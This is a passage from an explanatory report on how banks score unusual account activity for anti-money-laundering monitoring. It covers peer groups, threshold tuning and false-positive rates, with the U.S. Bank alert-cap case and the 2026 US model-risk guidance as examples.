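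Very regular accounts trigger alerts over trivial amounts. If a pensioner receives €1,800 a month with a standard deviation of €5, a birthday present of €50 gives a score of 10, higher than anything the restaurant is likely to reach. If most months are identical, the MAD is zero and the robust score requires a division by zero. The bank can deal with both problems by setting a minimum amount. For example, it might raise an alert only if the score exceeds 3 and the excess is at least €1,000. The student's €20,000 would then still raise an alert, but the pensioner's €50 would not. This minimum is a small uniform limit inside a customer-specific system, and it has the same weakness as other uniform limits, since someone could add €999 to the pensioner's account every month without raising an alert.

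### Scoring several quantities together

The earlier example of the restaurant that received €44,000, with €24,000 of it in cash, shows why a bank should score other measures besides the total. The total scores only 0.7, but the cash share of 55% scores about 6 if cash normally makes up 30% of receipts, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

However, each extra quantity monitored adds another chance of a false alarm. If an innocent customer exceeds a single threshold once in 740 months, an innocent customer with five such independent thresholds will exceed at least one about once in 148 months.

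Separate scores can also miss an odd combination. The restaurant's takings and its number of payments normally rise and fall together. Let *a* and *b* be the standard scores of the two quantities and ρ their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The Mahalanobis distance, a deviation score for several quantities at once, is then

*d* = √[(*a*² − 2ρ*ab* + *b*²) / (1 − ρ²)]

If the correlation between takings and payments is 0.9, a good month in which both are two standard deviations above normal has a distance of 2.1. If takings are two standard deviations above normal and payments are two below, the distance is 8.9, even though each is still only two standard deviations from its mean. In the second case, fewer customers appear to be spending much more, which could happen if someone were paying in a few large sums of criminal money.

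A reviewer can't do much with a number like 8.9 alone, so the alert should also show the quantities used to calculate it. Carminati, Maggi and Epifani (2015), who studied online banking fraud, complained that almost all existing approaches were black boxes that gave analysts no justification.

### Break points in one account

The calculations so far compare one period with a longer history. Break-point analysis, which Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001, looks for the point in an account's history where behaviour changes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010), Bolton and Hand moved a window of 24 transactions along each credit card account, used the first 20 to estimate normal spending and compared the last four with them. They then ranked accounts by a *t*-statistic, the difference between the two averages divided by the uncertainty of that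 difference.

Suppose the first 20 purchases average €40, the last four average €70, and both sets have a standard deviation of €20. A single purchase of €70 has a standard score of 1.5, which is unremarkable. For the four together,

*t* = (70 − 40) / (20 × √(1/20 + 1/4)) = 2.7

Four moderately large purchases in a row are much less likely to occur by chance than one. The window contains a fixed number of transactions, so it covers a day on a busy card and perhaps two months on a quiet one. This lets the method react quickly when a thief goes on a spending spree.

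Research on telephone fraud provides some evidence that an account's own past is worth using. The *Survey* describes a 1997 system by Fawcett and Provost that compared the number and duration of calls on each account with that account's legitimate use. It was more accurate and saved more money than several alternatives, including classifiers trained without the account's context and detectors of high usage, which are close to a uniform limit. But the phones were cloned, so a thief's calls appeared on top of an honest customer's, whereas a launderer may have controlled the account since it opened. Santander's customer E, for example, would soon have had a history in which receipts far above its stated turnover were normal.

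### Forming peer groups

A peer group gives the bank a standard that the customer's own history can't provide. *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* (Hand, 2007) uses Christmas as an example. A customer's spending just before Christmas is unusual compared with the rest of their year, so a system that uses only that customer's history may flag it. Other customers with similar habits are also spending more, so comparing the customer with them removes the false alarm.

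The restaurant gains in both directions. Express each restaurant's month as a percentage of its own yearly average, and suppose that the peers have a standard deviation of eight percentage points:

| Month | Restaurant's receipts | Score against its own past | As a share of its average | Peers' mean share | Score against peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | €52,000 | 2.0 | 130% | 128% | 0.3 |
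| January | €44,000 | 0.7 | 110% | 80% | 3.8 |

The restaurant's account activity in December looks high compared with its own past but ordinary compared with its peers. The following January, its activity looks ordinary compared with its past, but other restaurants are half empty, so the bank should ask why this one is not.

The simplest way to form a group is by business rules, such as "restaurants with 20 to 80 seats in the same city". Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, give examples from other fields: employees with the same job description, or health-care providers with the same speciality and location. Reviewers can understand such groups and explain them to an examiner, but inaccurate or incomplete records can put an account in the wrong group.

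Clustering instead groups customers by their behaviour. In K-means, a common method, the bank chooses the number of groups, K, and starts with K provisional centres. The program assigns each customer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its customers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Which customer is nearest depends on the units. The restaurant has €40,000 and 1,600 payments a month, a café has €39,000 and 5,000 payments, and a second restaurant has €46,000 and 1,500 payments. If the program treats one euro and one payment as equal, the café is nearer to the first restaurant, at a distance of about 3,500, compared with about 6,000 for the second restaurant. If it first divides each quantity by its standard deviation, say €15,000 and 1,000 payments, the second restaurant is nearer, at 0.4 compared with 3.4 for the café. The bank should therefore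 rescale the quantities before it clusters customers.

Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study in which Alexandre and Balsa sorted about 2.4 million clients of a financial institution into seven clusters and labeled two of them risky. One contained clients with many small transactions, and the other contained older accounts with larger ones. Alexandre and Balsa then used decision trees to find simple rules that reproduced the clusters, presumably because bank staff find rules easier to work with. In another study, Larik and Haider used about 8.2 million transactions to cluster clients, then scored each new transaction by comparing its size and frequency with the client's cluster.

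*Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) applied a method called Mapper to a year of data on about 1.4 million bank customers. Mapper draws a network whose nodes are overlapping groups of similar customers. The paper used three such networks and labelled customers as anomalous by majority vote. One of its examples is a customer with many large incoming payments whose account resembled that of a money mule, someone who moves money for criminals.

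None of this shows how much laundering the clusters find. Larik and Haider had no labelled cases to test against, and a convincing example gives little information about the cases a method missed. Jensen and Iosifidis found the same weakness across the field, where studies that flag suspicious behaviour without labelled data often contain little evaluation.

### Testing peer groups on payment cards

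Peer-group analysis compares each account with the accounts that behaved most like it in the past. Bolton and Hand proposed this too in 2001. According to the *Survey*, they chose peers for each credit card account using 13 weeks of spending, followed the accounts for the next four weeks, and measured how far each had moved from the centre of its peer group.

Weston and colleagues later tested a version of the method on cards with known fraud. Hand reports that the test covered 4,159 accounts, each with at least 80 transactions over four months and no fraud in the first three. In the fourth month, 241 of them (5.8%) had fraud.

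The test had two stages. To choose the peers, the researchers divided the first three months into eight periods. For each account in each period, they calculated the amount spent, the number of transactions, and how evenly the spending was spread across 17 categories (16 groups of merchants and one for cash machines). That gave 24 numbers per account. They rescaled the numbers within each period so that no quantity dominated, then looked for the accounts with the most similar numbers.

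In the fourth month, the program calculated the same three quantities every midnight over the previous seven days. It used the Mahalanobis distance to compare each account with its 100 closest peers that had been active that week. The program did not test accounts with no transactions that day, so an unusually long period of inactivity could never trigger an alert. The researchers also tried windows of 1, 3, 5 and 14 days.

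Weston and colleagues measured success by the share of defrauded accounts that the method missed for a given number of flags a day, which suits a bank that can investigate only a limited number. To test whether comparing accounts with their peers did more than identify those that were unusual for the whole population, they enlarged each peer group to include every other account, in effect giving all customers the same baseline. They concluded that some card accounts move closely enough together to reveal fraud, and that peer comparison detected frauds that were not outliers in the population as a whole. They reported the difference as curves rather than a single figure.

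This is good evidence that the comparison with similar customers adds something, but a bank shouldn't expect the same performance. The test included only busy accounts, for which peers are easier to find. Fraud was also far more common than in practice, at about 145 times the rate Bolton and Hand cite, which is 0.04% of active accounts a month. If a system catches half of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, about 25% of the accounts it flags are innocent at the test's level of fraud, and 98% at the lower one.

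### A new customer's first months

A threshold calculated from a short history is unreliable. The figure of one false alarm in 740 months applies when the bank knows the customer's true mean and standard deviation. If the bank estimates them from 12 months of history, a false alarm occurs about once in 134 months, and if it estimates them from three months, about once in 16.

Peers can fill the gap until the customer has enough history. Let *n* be the number of months of history and *k* a number that the bank chooses. The bank gives the customer's own average a weight of

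*w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

and the peer mean the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Suppose a new building contractor has received an average of €64,000 a month for two months, similar contractors receive €40,000, and *k* is six months. Then *w* = 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25, and

expected activity = 0.25 × €64,000 + 0.75 × €40,000 = €46,000

If the contractor's average stays at €64,000, the expected figure gradually moves towards it:

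| Months of history | Weight on own average | Expected activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | €40,000 |
| 2 | 0.25 | €46,000 |
| 6 | 0.50 | €52,000 |
| 12 | 0.67 | €56,000 |
| 24 | 0.80 | €59,200 |

The value of *k* is the number of months after which the customer's own history counts as much as the peers. The bank can choose it by judgement or estimate it from older accounts. The best estimate depends on two variances (squared standard deviations): how much a typical customer's months vary around that customer's own mean, and how much the true means differ between customers.

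*k* = variance within customers / variance between customers

*k* is large when customers are alike but each one's activity is erratic from month to month, in which case the bank should rely on the peers, and small when each customer is steady but they differ greatly in size.

The contractors with 12 months of history provide an estimate of *k*. If their monthly amounts have a standard deviation of €12,000 around each contractor's own mean, the variance within customers is 144 million. If the variance of their 12-month averages is 36 million, chance variation from month to month accounts for 144 / 12 = 12 million of it. The remaining 24 million is the variance between customers, so *k* = 144 / 24 = 6.

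For restaurants, *k* could be very different. If a restaurant's monthly figures have a standard deviation of €6,000 and the true means of different restaurants have a standard deviation of €12,000, *k* is 36 / 144 = 0.25. A new restaurant with the same two months at €64,000 would have an expected figure of about €61,300, because two steady months are better evidence of its size than the group average. It is therefore hard to justify using a single *k* for every type of customer. The bank can check its choice by trying several values on old accounts and seeing which best predicts the third month from the first two.

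This estimate of *k* assumes that customers are honest. A launderer can choose what activity to show in the first months, and a small *k* lets that false history become the baseline within weeks. A bank may therefore set *k* higher than the estimate, accepting more alerts on honest customers who differ from their peers.

To score the contractor's third month, the bank also needs a standard deviation that allows for the uncertain mean. Under the same assumptions it is

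€12,000 × √(1 + 1 / (*n* + *k*)) = €12,000 × √(1 + 1/8) = about €12,700

A third month of €90,000 is €44,000 above the expected figure, a score of 3.5. The first two months should be scored too, since blending includes them in the baseline whether or not they were normal. A two-month average of €64,000 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean for this peer group.

If possible, the peers should be at the same stage as the account being compared. Bolton and Hand note that people with their first credit card usually start cautiously, while those who transfer a balance from another card do not. The bank can also use the customer's stated profile in place of the peer mean, or compare the two before relying on either.

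### When the peer group is wrong

A group that mixes different kinds of customer has a baseline that fits none of them. Suppose a bank puts 50 small restaurants (mean €40,000, standard deviation €6,000) in a group with 50 large ones (mean €300,000, standard deviation €30,000). The group's mean is €170,000 and its standard deviation about €132,000. A small restaurant that suddenly receives €300,000 then has a score of 1.0.

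Weston and colleagues propose a measure that would expose this. At each date, it averages the squared distance between the account and each of its peers, and it then averages the results over time. A smaller value means the peers follow the account more closely. They accept that the method won't work for every account, so a bank could use the measure to find customers without good peers and rely on those customers' own history or stated profile instead.

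As peer groups get narrower, they eventually become so small that one account can shift the threshold substantially. If five restaurants receive €34,000, €37,000, €40,000, €43,000 and €46,000, the mean plus three standard deviations is about €54,000. If a restaurant receiving €70,000 replaces the one receiving €46,000, the threshold rises to about €88,000, although nothing has changed at the other four. In a group of 100 with the same original mean and spread, the same replacement would raise it only to about €57,000. No single group size suits all accounts, and Weston and colleagues also describe a way to choose the size automatically for each one.

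Offenders in a peer group can hide one another by raising the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group of 20 car washes, for example, 12 might be honest and receive between €12,000 and €18,000 a month, with a mean of €15,000, while the other eight launder money and receive €35,000 each. The group's mean would be €23,000 and its standard deviation about €10,100, so each launderer would be only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A phrase like "common to the sector", the NatWest reviewer's comment on Fowler Oldfield's cash, is therefore a weak reason to close an alert.

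The median and MAD do better here, but not well enough to flag the launderers. If the honest car washes' figures are evenly spread, the median is about €17,200 and the MAD about €4,400, so each launderer scores about 2.8, just under a threshold of three. Once offenders make up more than half of the group, the median is one of their figures and the honest car washes start to look unusual.

Weston and colleagues suggest another defence, keeping only the 75% of a group's members that are closest to their own peer groups at the time, so that an account that has just departed from its peers can't distort anyone else's baseline. This works well against scattered cases of card fraud but would work less well against the car washes, because the eight launderers resemble one another and may not be far from their own peers.

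Customers can also be in the wrong peer group. If a bank's trade codes are as unreliable as Santander's were, and it groups customers by those codes, it will compare many businesses with the wrong peers. Some customers will have misstated their trade deliberately, since a launderer with a lot of cash benefits from claiming a trade in which cash is normal.

Clustering by behaviour avoids the problem of false trade codes, but it can let suspicious activity determine which peers a customer is compared with. Suppose the student receives €21,200 a month for several months and the bank then re-clusters its customers. The program may group the student with small shops that receive an average of €20,000 a month, with a standard deviation of €5,000. The student's score would then fall from 100 to 0.2. Weston and colleagues avoided this in their test by choosing peers from the first three months and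 looking for fraud in the fourth. A bank that updates its groups can score customers against both their old and new groups, and have a reviewer look at anyone who moves between very different groups, such as from students to shops.

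## Setting and testing alert thresholds

Most of the examples so far raise an alert at three standard deviations above the mean, but that is only a convention, and each bank has to choose its own threshold. A lower threshold gives reviewers more innocent customers to look at, and a higher one lets more criminals through.

### Why most alerts are false

In the illustrative bank from the first section, criminals use 100 of the 100,000 accounts, and the monitoring catches 80 of those 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 93% of its alerts were false. At 2%, reviewers receive 80 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones, so about 96% are false. At 0.5%, the number of false alerts falls to about 500, or 86% of the total.

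Odds show how much a single alert tells the bank. Before any monitoring, the odds that criminals use a given account are 1 to 999. With *p*, *d* and *f* as in the first section (the fraction of accounts in criminal use, the fraction of those that the system catches, and the false-positive rate), an alert multiplies those odds by *d* / *f*:

odds that an alert is right = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*d* / *f*)

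Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 is involved in illicit activity, and an alert rule flags 80% of those customers and 2% of innocent ones. The odds that a flagged customer is involved are then (1/999) × (0.80/0.02) = 40/999, or about 1 to 25. The alert raises the odds 40-fold, but it is still probably wrong. For half of the alerts to be right, the bank would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.08%, or about one innocent customer in 1,250.

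If innocent customers' monthly activity followed a bell curve, a threshold of about 2.05 standard deviations would give the bank a false-positive rate of 2%, 2.58 would give 0.5%, and 3.16 would give 0.08%. But a higher threshold usually misses more launderers. Suppose lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.5% also reduces the number of launderers caught from 80 to 60. The bank would then lose 1,518 alerts, of which 20, or 1.3%, were correct.

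The bank needs that 1.3% figure for its decision because it describes the alerts that the change would remove. The false-positive share covers all alerts and falls only from 96% to 89%. Someone has to review the cases near the threshold to find out how many are suspicious.

### Tuning one threshold

Tuning is the process of setting, testing and adjusting a threshold. There is no standard method, according to *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review of banks' systems by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. Banks in the review commonly started from past transactions and set the threshold at a percentile or at a certain number of standard deviations from the mean.

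Suppose a bank has 2,000 small restaurants as customers and wants a threshold for the cash they deposit in a month. A year of data gives 24,000 monthly totals. The bank starts with the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the totals do not exceed, which is €22,000. The table shows the totals and what reviewers later found:

| Cash deposited in the month | Monthly totals | Cases reviewed | Suspicious cases |
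|---|---|---|---|
| Over €25,000 | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| €22,000 to €25,000 | 140 | 140 | 7 |
| €20,000 to €22,000 | 360 | 120 | 4 |
| €18,000 to €20,000 | 600 | 150 | 0 |
| €18,000 or less | 22,800 | 0 | Unknown |

Before switching the rule on, the bank replays the year's data through it. The UAE's central bank expects such a test (*Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing*, 2021). The replay should produce 240 alerts, or 20 a month. If it produces 180, the rule is probably set up wrongly. HKMA ran a similar check on the banks it reviewed, rebuilding their rules from the written specifications and comparing the resulting alerts with the real ones. Most of the rules worked as intended.

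A replay can't reveal errors in the data it uses. NatWest's software recorded some cash deposits as cheques, so a replay of the same records would have missed the same cash. A bank therefore also has to compare its monitoring data with the original payment records.

The bank then runs an above-the-line test to see whether it could raise the threshold without missing many suspicious cases. Reviewers have already dealt with these alerts, so the results are on file. Raising the threshold to €25,000 would save 140 reviews a year but miss seven suspicious cases, or 5% of the alerts removed, so the bank decides against it.

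The below-the-line test takes more work because nobody has looked at those cases before. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes the usual method, in which the bank lowers the threshold and has analysts review the extra alerts. Here they review a random 120 of the 360 totals between €20,000 and €22,000 and find four suspicious cases, or 3.3%. That suggests about 12 in the whole band, although the sample is so small that anything from 5 to 30 is plausible.

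Whether 12 more suspicious cases justify 360 more reviews depends on what a missed case costs. Let *c* be the cost of a review, *m* the cost of missing a suspicious case, and *y* the fraction of cases in the band that are suspicious. Lowering the threshold to cover the band is worthwhile if

*y* × *m* > *c*

If a review costs €50, the bank spends €1,500 for each suspicious case it finds in this band, so it should lower the threshold if missing one costs more than that. Deloitte points out that nobody knows *m*, the cost of a missed case, because there is no fixed fine for one, and that banks' decisions therefore tend to be subjective. The formula is still useful because it shows that a bank that refuses to lower its threshold is treating a missed case as costing no more than €1,500.

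If the bank lowers the threshold to €20,000, alerts rise from 20 to 50 a month, and the suspicious cases caught rise from 18 to about 30 a year. The false-positive share also rises, from 92.5% to 95%, so a manager who judged the system by that figure alone would reject the change.

Deloitte also warns against letting the wish to keep costs low influence how analysts judge the extra cases. One precaution is to mix these cases with ordinary alerts, so that reviewers don't know which ones could lead to more work.

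The bank then records the data, the samples, the results and the reasons for its decision. Under CBUAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, changes need the approval of the compliance officer, the money-laundering reporting officer or senior management, and the bank must define who may set or alter expected-activity profiles. Without that control, a salesperson could raise a good customer's expected turnover to spare the customer questions.

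The banks in HKMA's review repeated the exercise every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after alerts surged, products changed or a new laundering method appeared. SAS's *Using K Nearest Neighbours algorithm in scenario tuning* estimates that setting an initial threshold or running a below-the-line analysis takes about 14 days per rule, and that an average bank has 20 to 30 rules, for a total of 280 to 420 days.

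SAS, which sells monitoring software, proposes to save half of that time with an algorithm that would label each unreviewed case according to the most similar cases investigators have already judged. If two of the three nearest cases were worth reviewing, for instance, it would label the new case the same way. This may work for familiar patterns, but in a below-the-line test all the judged cases come from above the line. A kind of laundering that occurs only below the line would have no similar cases to match, and finding such activity is the main reason for running the test.

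Tuning each rule separately can also cause a bank to miss suspicious cases, because several rules may catch the same customers. Suppose that six of the seven suspicious cases between €22,000 and €25,000 also trigger a rule on the share of cash in total receipts. If the bank raises the cash threshold to €25,000, the other rule still catches those six. But if a colleague relaxes that rule in the same month because the cash threshold already catches them, the bank misses all seven. The bank should test both changes together on past transactions before making either.

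### When a sample finds nothing

The reviewers found no suspicious cases among the 150 they sampled between €18,000 and €20,000. That does not mean the band contains none. If a fraction *r* of the cases in a band is suspicious, the chance that a random sample of *n* misses all of them is about (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *r* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3 / *n*

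The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If none of *n* sampled cases is suspicious, the missed rate in that band is therefore below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence:

| Sampled cases, none suspicious | Upper limit on the missed rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For the band between €18,000 and €20,000, the limit is 2% of 600, or 12 cases. The bank expected to find that many in the band it has just decided to cover, so a clean sample of 150 is weak evidence that it can stop at €20,000. A clean sample of 300 would lower the limit to six cases.

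The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every suspicious case they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. It also assumes a random sample. A bank that picks the customers with the best paperwork will find nothing suspicious, however much laundering the band contains.

A below-the-line test also covers only cases near the line. The student described earlier received €21,200 in a month at a bank with a uniform limit of €50,000. If the bank samples totals between €45,000 and €50,000, it will never look at the student. The bank can learn from the test that €50,000 is too high for customers near that figure, but not that a single figure is the wrong way to monitor students. Sampling customers at random from the whole bank would not help much either. If one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

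### One threshold for all, for each segment or for each customer

A segment is a group of customers for whom the bank sets the same threshold. HKMA gives individuals, wealthy individuals, small and medium-sized businesses, large companies and financial institutions as examples, and a bank can divide each of these again into high, medium and low risk. That makes 15 segments. Suppose a bank with 100,000 customers has 25 monitoring rules and wants a below-the-line sample of 300 cases for every threshold:

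| Choice | Thresholds | Cases to review | Data needed besides transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all | 25 | 7,500 | None |
| One for each segment | 375 | 112,500 | Every customer's correct type and risk rating |
| One for each customer | 2.5 million | 7,500, if the bank tests only the formula | A history, peer group or stated profile for every customer |

At 45 minutes a case, reviewing 112,500 cases would take about 50 people a year. A bank with many segments will therefore have to use smaller samples or test only the riskiest segments properly. With 30 cases for each threshold, the bank would review only 11,250 cases, but a clean sample would then rule out only a missed rate above 10%.

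A bank with customer-specific thresholds tests the formula that produces them, because a customer with only 12 monthly totals cannot provide a sample of 300. If the bank raises an alert at three standard deviations for every customer, it can sample customers of any size with scores between 2.5 and 3 and decide whether three is the right number. This takes no more work than testing a uniform limit.

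Customer-specific baselines take work to maintain. The bank has to recalculate 100,000 of them regularly, and if a reviewer asks why one restaurant's limit is €58,000, it has to be able to reconstruct how that limit was set. A sample across all customers is also unlikely to expose a single faulty baseline. For example, if criminal money has raised one importer's mean, the importer's score may be only 0.5, so the test of scores between 2.5 and 3 will not include it.

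Segments are the usual compromise, but like any threshold based on customer type, they can miss activity that is unusual for a particular customer. A small restaurant that normally deposits €4,000 in cash a month could deposit €19,000 without triggering an alert. HKMA found that badly drawn segments led to more false positives at some banks, and warned that they could also leave higher risks unmonitored.

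### How staffing set the threshold at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, adjusted its alerts to match the number of people available to review them. Its parent company accepted the account in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true when it settled criminal charges in 2018.

From April 2004 the bank used a program called SearchSpace. One of its tools, the Security Blanket, scored each transaction by how unusual it was compared with that customer's expected activity. But on the vendor's advice, the bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every score above a chosen level. The number fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. These quotas, which officials called "alert caps", limited the reviewers' work and did not block any payments.

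With a quota of alerts, the threshold for one customer depends on how many other customers there are and what they do. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, almost all innocent, and their scores follow a bell curve. A quota of 500 alerts then works like a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations. If the bank doubles in size and keeps the quota, the threshold rises to 2.81, and a customer with a score of 2.7 no longer triggers an alert. If 200 launderers with very high scores open accounts, they account for 200 of the 500 alerts, and 200 other unusual accounts no longer trigger one.

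If a bank recalculates a percentile threshold every month, the top 0.5% of scores will contain the same number of customers however much crime there is. It is safer to calculate the threshold once from past data and keep that figure until the next review.

The bank also had 22 rules, which it called Queries. It usually justified the smaller Security Blanket quota by saying that the Queries were more likely to find suspicious activity. This reasoning favours targeted rules over a general deviation score, but the bank then put quotas on the six Queries that produced the most alerts. Its report on wire transfers for June 2013 listed over 57,000 customers with alerts, possibly including some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

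Another setting stopped a Query from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, whatever had happened since. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a limited review of three Queries found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The rule applied even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report, although a bank has some reason to avoid repeating the same alert every day.

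The bank knew its thresholds were missing suspicious activity because it had run below-the-line tests from at least 2007. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that staff had tested 47 cases less than 10% outside the threshold and had filed reports on 17 of them. The officer gave this rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The sample was small, so the true rate was probably somewhere between 24% and 50%. The anti-money-laundering officer added that a regulator could easily argue for reviewing more alerts.

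Later tests gave even higher figures. In November 2011 the employee who ran them reported averages of 30% to 80% across four Queries for the previous year, and FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. If half of the cases just below a threshold are suspicious, lowering it is worthwhile under the formula above unless a missed case costs less than two reviews.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank did not have enough investigators. For much of the period it had 25 to 30, and in 2012, with assets of over $340 billion, it had 32. In April 2012 it stopped the threshold tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would later cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it was based on a small sample in which fewer than half had crossed it. The argument also did not account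 for how long the others would take.

A new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, but chose them to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly number stayed between 380 and 610. An examiner who saw only the new settings would have found nothing odd about them, so examiners need to know how a bank chose its thresholds in order to judge them.

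When the bank later reanalysed six months of transactions without these restrictions, it produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million. About 9% of the additional alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the below-the-line tests, probably because those tests covered only activity just below the threshold. The reanalysis also included money transfers that the bank had not monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts.

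The bank's parent agreed to pay $528 million under the settlement, and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. In 2020, FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, according to Orrick's *Former Bank Executive Assessed $450,000 Penalty* (2020).

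Every bank has a limited number of reviewers, so it makes sense for them to look at the worst cases first. The number of alerts should still determine the number of reviewers, because FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says that a bank should staff its monitoring according to its risks and transaction volume. One bank in HKMA's review used software to score its alerts, send the high-risk ones to reviewers and close the low-risk ones automatically. Staff also checked a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracked how many the software had closed wrongly. U.S. Bank stopped doing its equivalent of this check in April 2012.

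### The US model-risk guidance of April 2026

U.S. Bank did not have SearchSpace, its transaction monitoring software, independently checked, although its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), recommended this in 2008 and again in 2010. As late as 2013, the employee who managed the software was writing the validation himself and asking a colleague to sign that he had read it.

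The guidance on such checks changed on 17 April 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a model's output. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance also replaces a 2021 statement on how the 2011 guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

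The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rules with no such theories "underpinning their design or use". The guidance covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing.

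Those last few words about design matter for thresholds. Here is how the definition seems to apply to some of the methods described so far:

| Monitoring method | Is it a model? |
|---|---|
| €50,000 for every account, chosen because it is a round number | No |
| €22,000 in cash for small restaurants, taken from the 99th percentile | Arguable: the software only compares two numbers, but the bank used statistics to choose one of them |
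| Mean plus three standard deviations for each customer | Arguable: the method is statistical, but a spreadsheet could do it |
| Mahalanobis distance from the 100 most similar accounts | Yes |
| An AI agent that reviews alerts | Outside the guidance |

A bank could therefore leave a badly chosen uniform limit out of its model-risk programme but have to validate a carefully built baseline. This gives it only a weak reason to prefer the uniform limit, because the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices caused by poor model-risk management.

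Even a plain fixed limit needs testing. FFIEC tells examiners to check that a bank's monitoring uses reasonable filtering criteria and that someone independent has verified the programming. New York's rule, as reproduced by Justia in March 2024, requires testing a system before and after it goes live and documenting its rules, assumptions and thresholds. Neither requirement depends on whether the threshold counts as a model. U.S. Bank's penalties were for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, which also applies either way.

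The guidance is still a useful checklist for a statistical baseline, especially where it recommends comparing a model's output with what actually happened. If the baseline predicts that a restaurant will receive €40,000 next month, the bank can later compare that forecast with the actual receipts. It can't test how well the baseline finds launderers in the same way, because it never learns about most of the ones it missed. A baseline can therefore forecast accurately and still be poor at finding launderers, so the bank also needs below-the-line samples.

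The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 4 November, gives examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI at national banks. Its title is the US government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and suggests that some principles of model-risk management may also be useful for these systems.

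The framework classifies systems by a different test from the April definition. The OCC (2026) advises examiners that a bank may rate a system's risk by the consequences of failure, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts without human review would need stricter controls than one that only summarises them for a reviewer, even if both run on the same AI model.

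## What studies show about false alarms and missed cases

A bank that compares its own threshold test results with those of other banks will most often hear that 95% to 98% of alerts are false.

### Where the 95–98% figure comes from

The claim that 95% of alerts are false positives was still circulating in April 2026, when Irwin (2026), an executive at the compliance vendor Shufti, published *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator’s problem*. Academic papers repeat similar figures, which they take from a think tank and a consultancy. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) takes its range of 95–98% from *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU* (Lannoo and Parlour, 2021), a think-tank report that draws on a task force's discussions. Jensen and Iosifidis cite a 2019 McKinsey article as saying that over 98% of alerts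 "can be" false, which sounds more like a bad case than an average.

The only recent survey figure comes from a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group, quoted in *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, a blog post by the vendor Sanction Scanner. In that study, 2% to 4% of alerts were serious enough for a suspicious activity report, which would make the other 96% to 98% false. Official statistics can't confirm this rate because they cover reports, not alerts. US firms filed roughly 300,000 suspicious activity reports a month in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters, but nobody seems to publish the corresponding number of alerts.

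Research data and the U.S. Bank case give firmer numbers. The first and third rows of this table come from studies that Jensen and Iosifidis review:

| Data | What was flagged | Number flagged | Judged suspicious | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institution (Zhang and Trubey) | Alerts | 6,113 | 34 | 99.4% |
| Undisclosed bank (Eddin and colleagues) | Accounts | About 400,000 | Under 3% | Over 97% |
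| Norwegian bank (Jullum and colleagues) | Transactions | 16,942 | 750 | 95.6% |
| U.S. Bank, reanalysis of six months | Additional alerts | 24,179 | 2,121 | 91% |
| U.S. Bank, below-the-line test of 2009 | Cases just outside the threshold | 47 | 17 | 64% |

The common claim is roughly right for the banks in these studies, but the share varies. A low share can also be a bad sign. U.S. Bank's figures were low because they came from activity it should have been reviewing but wasn't.

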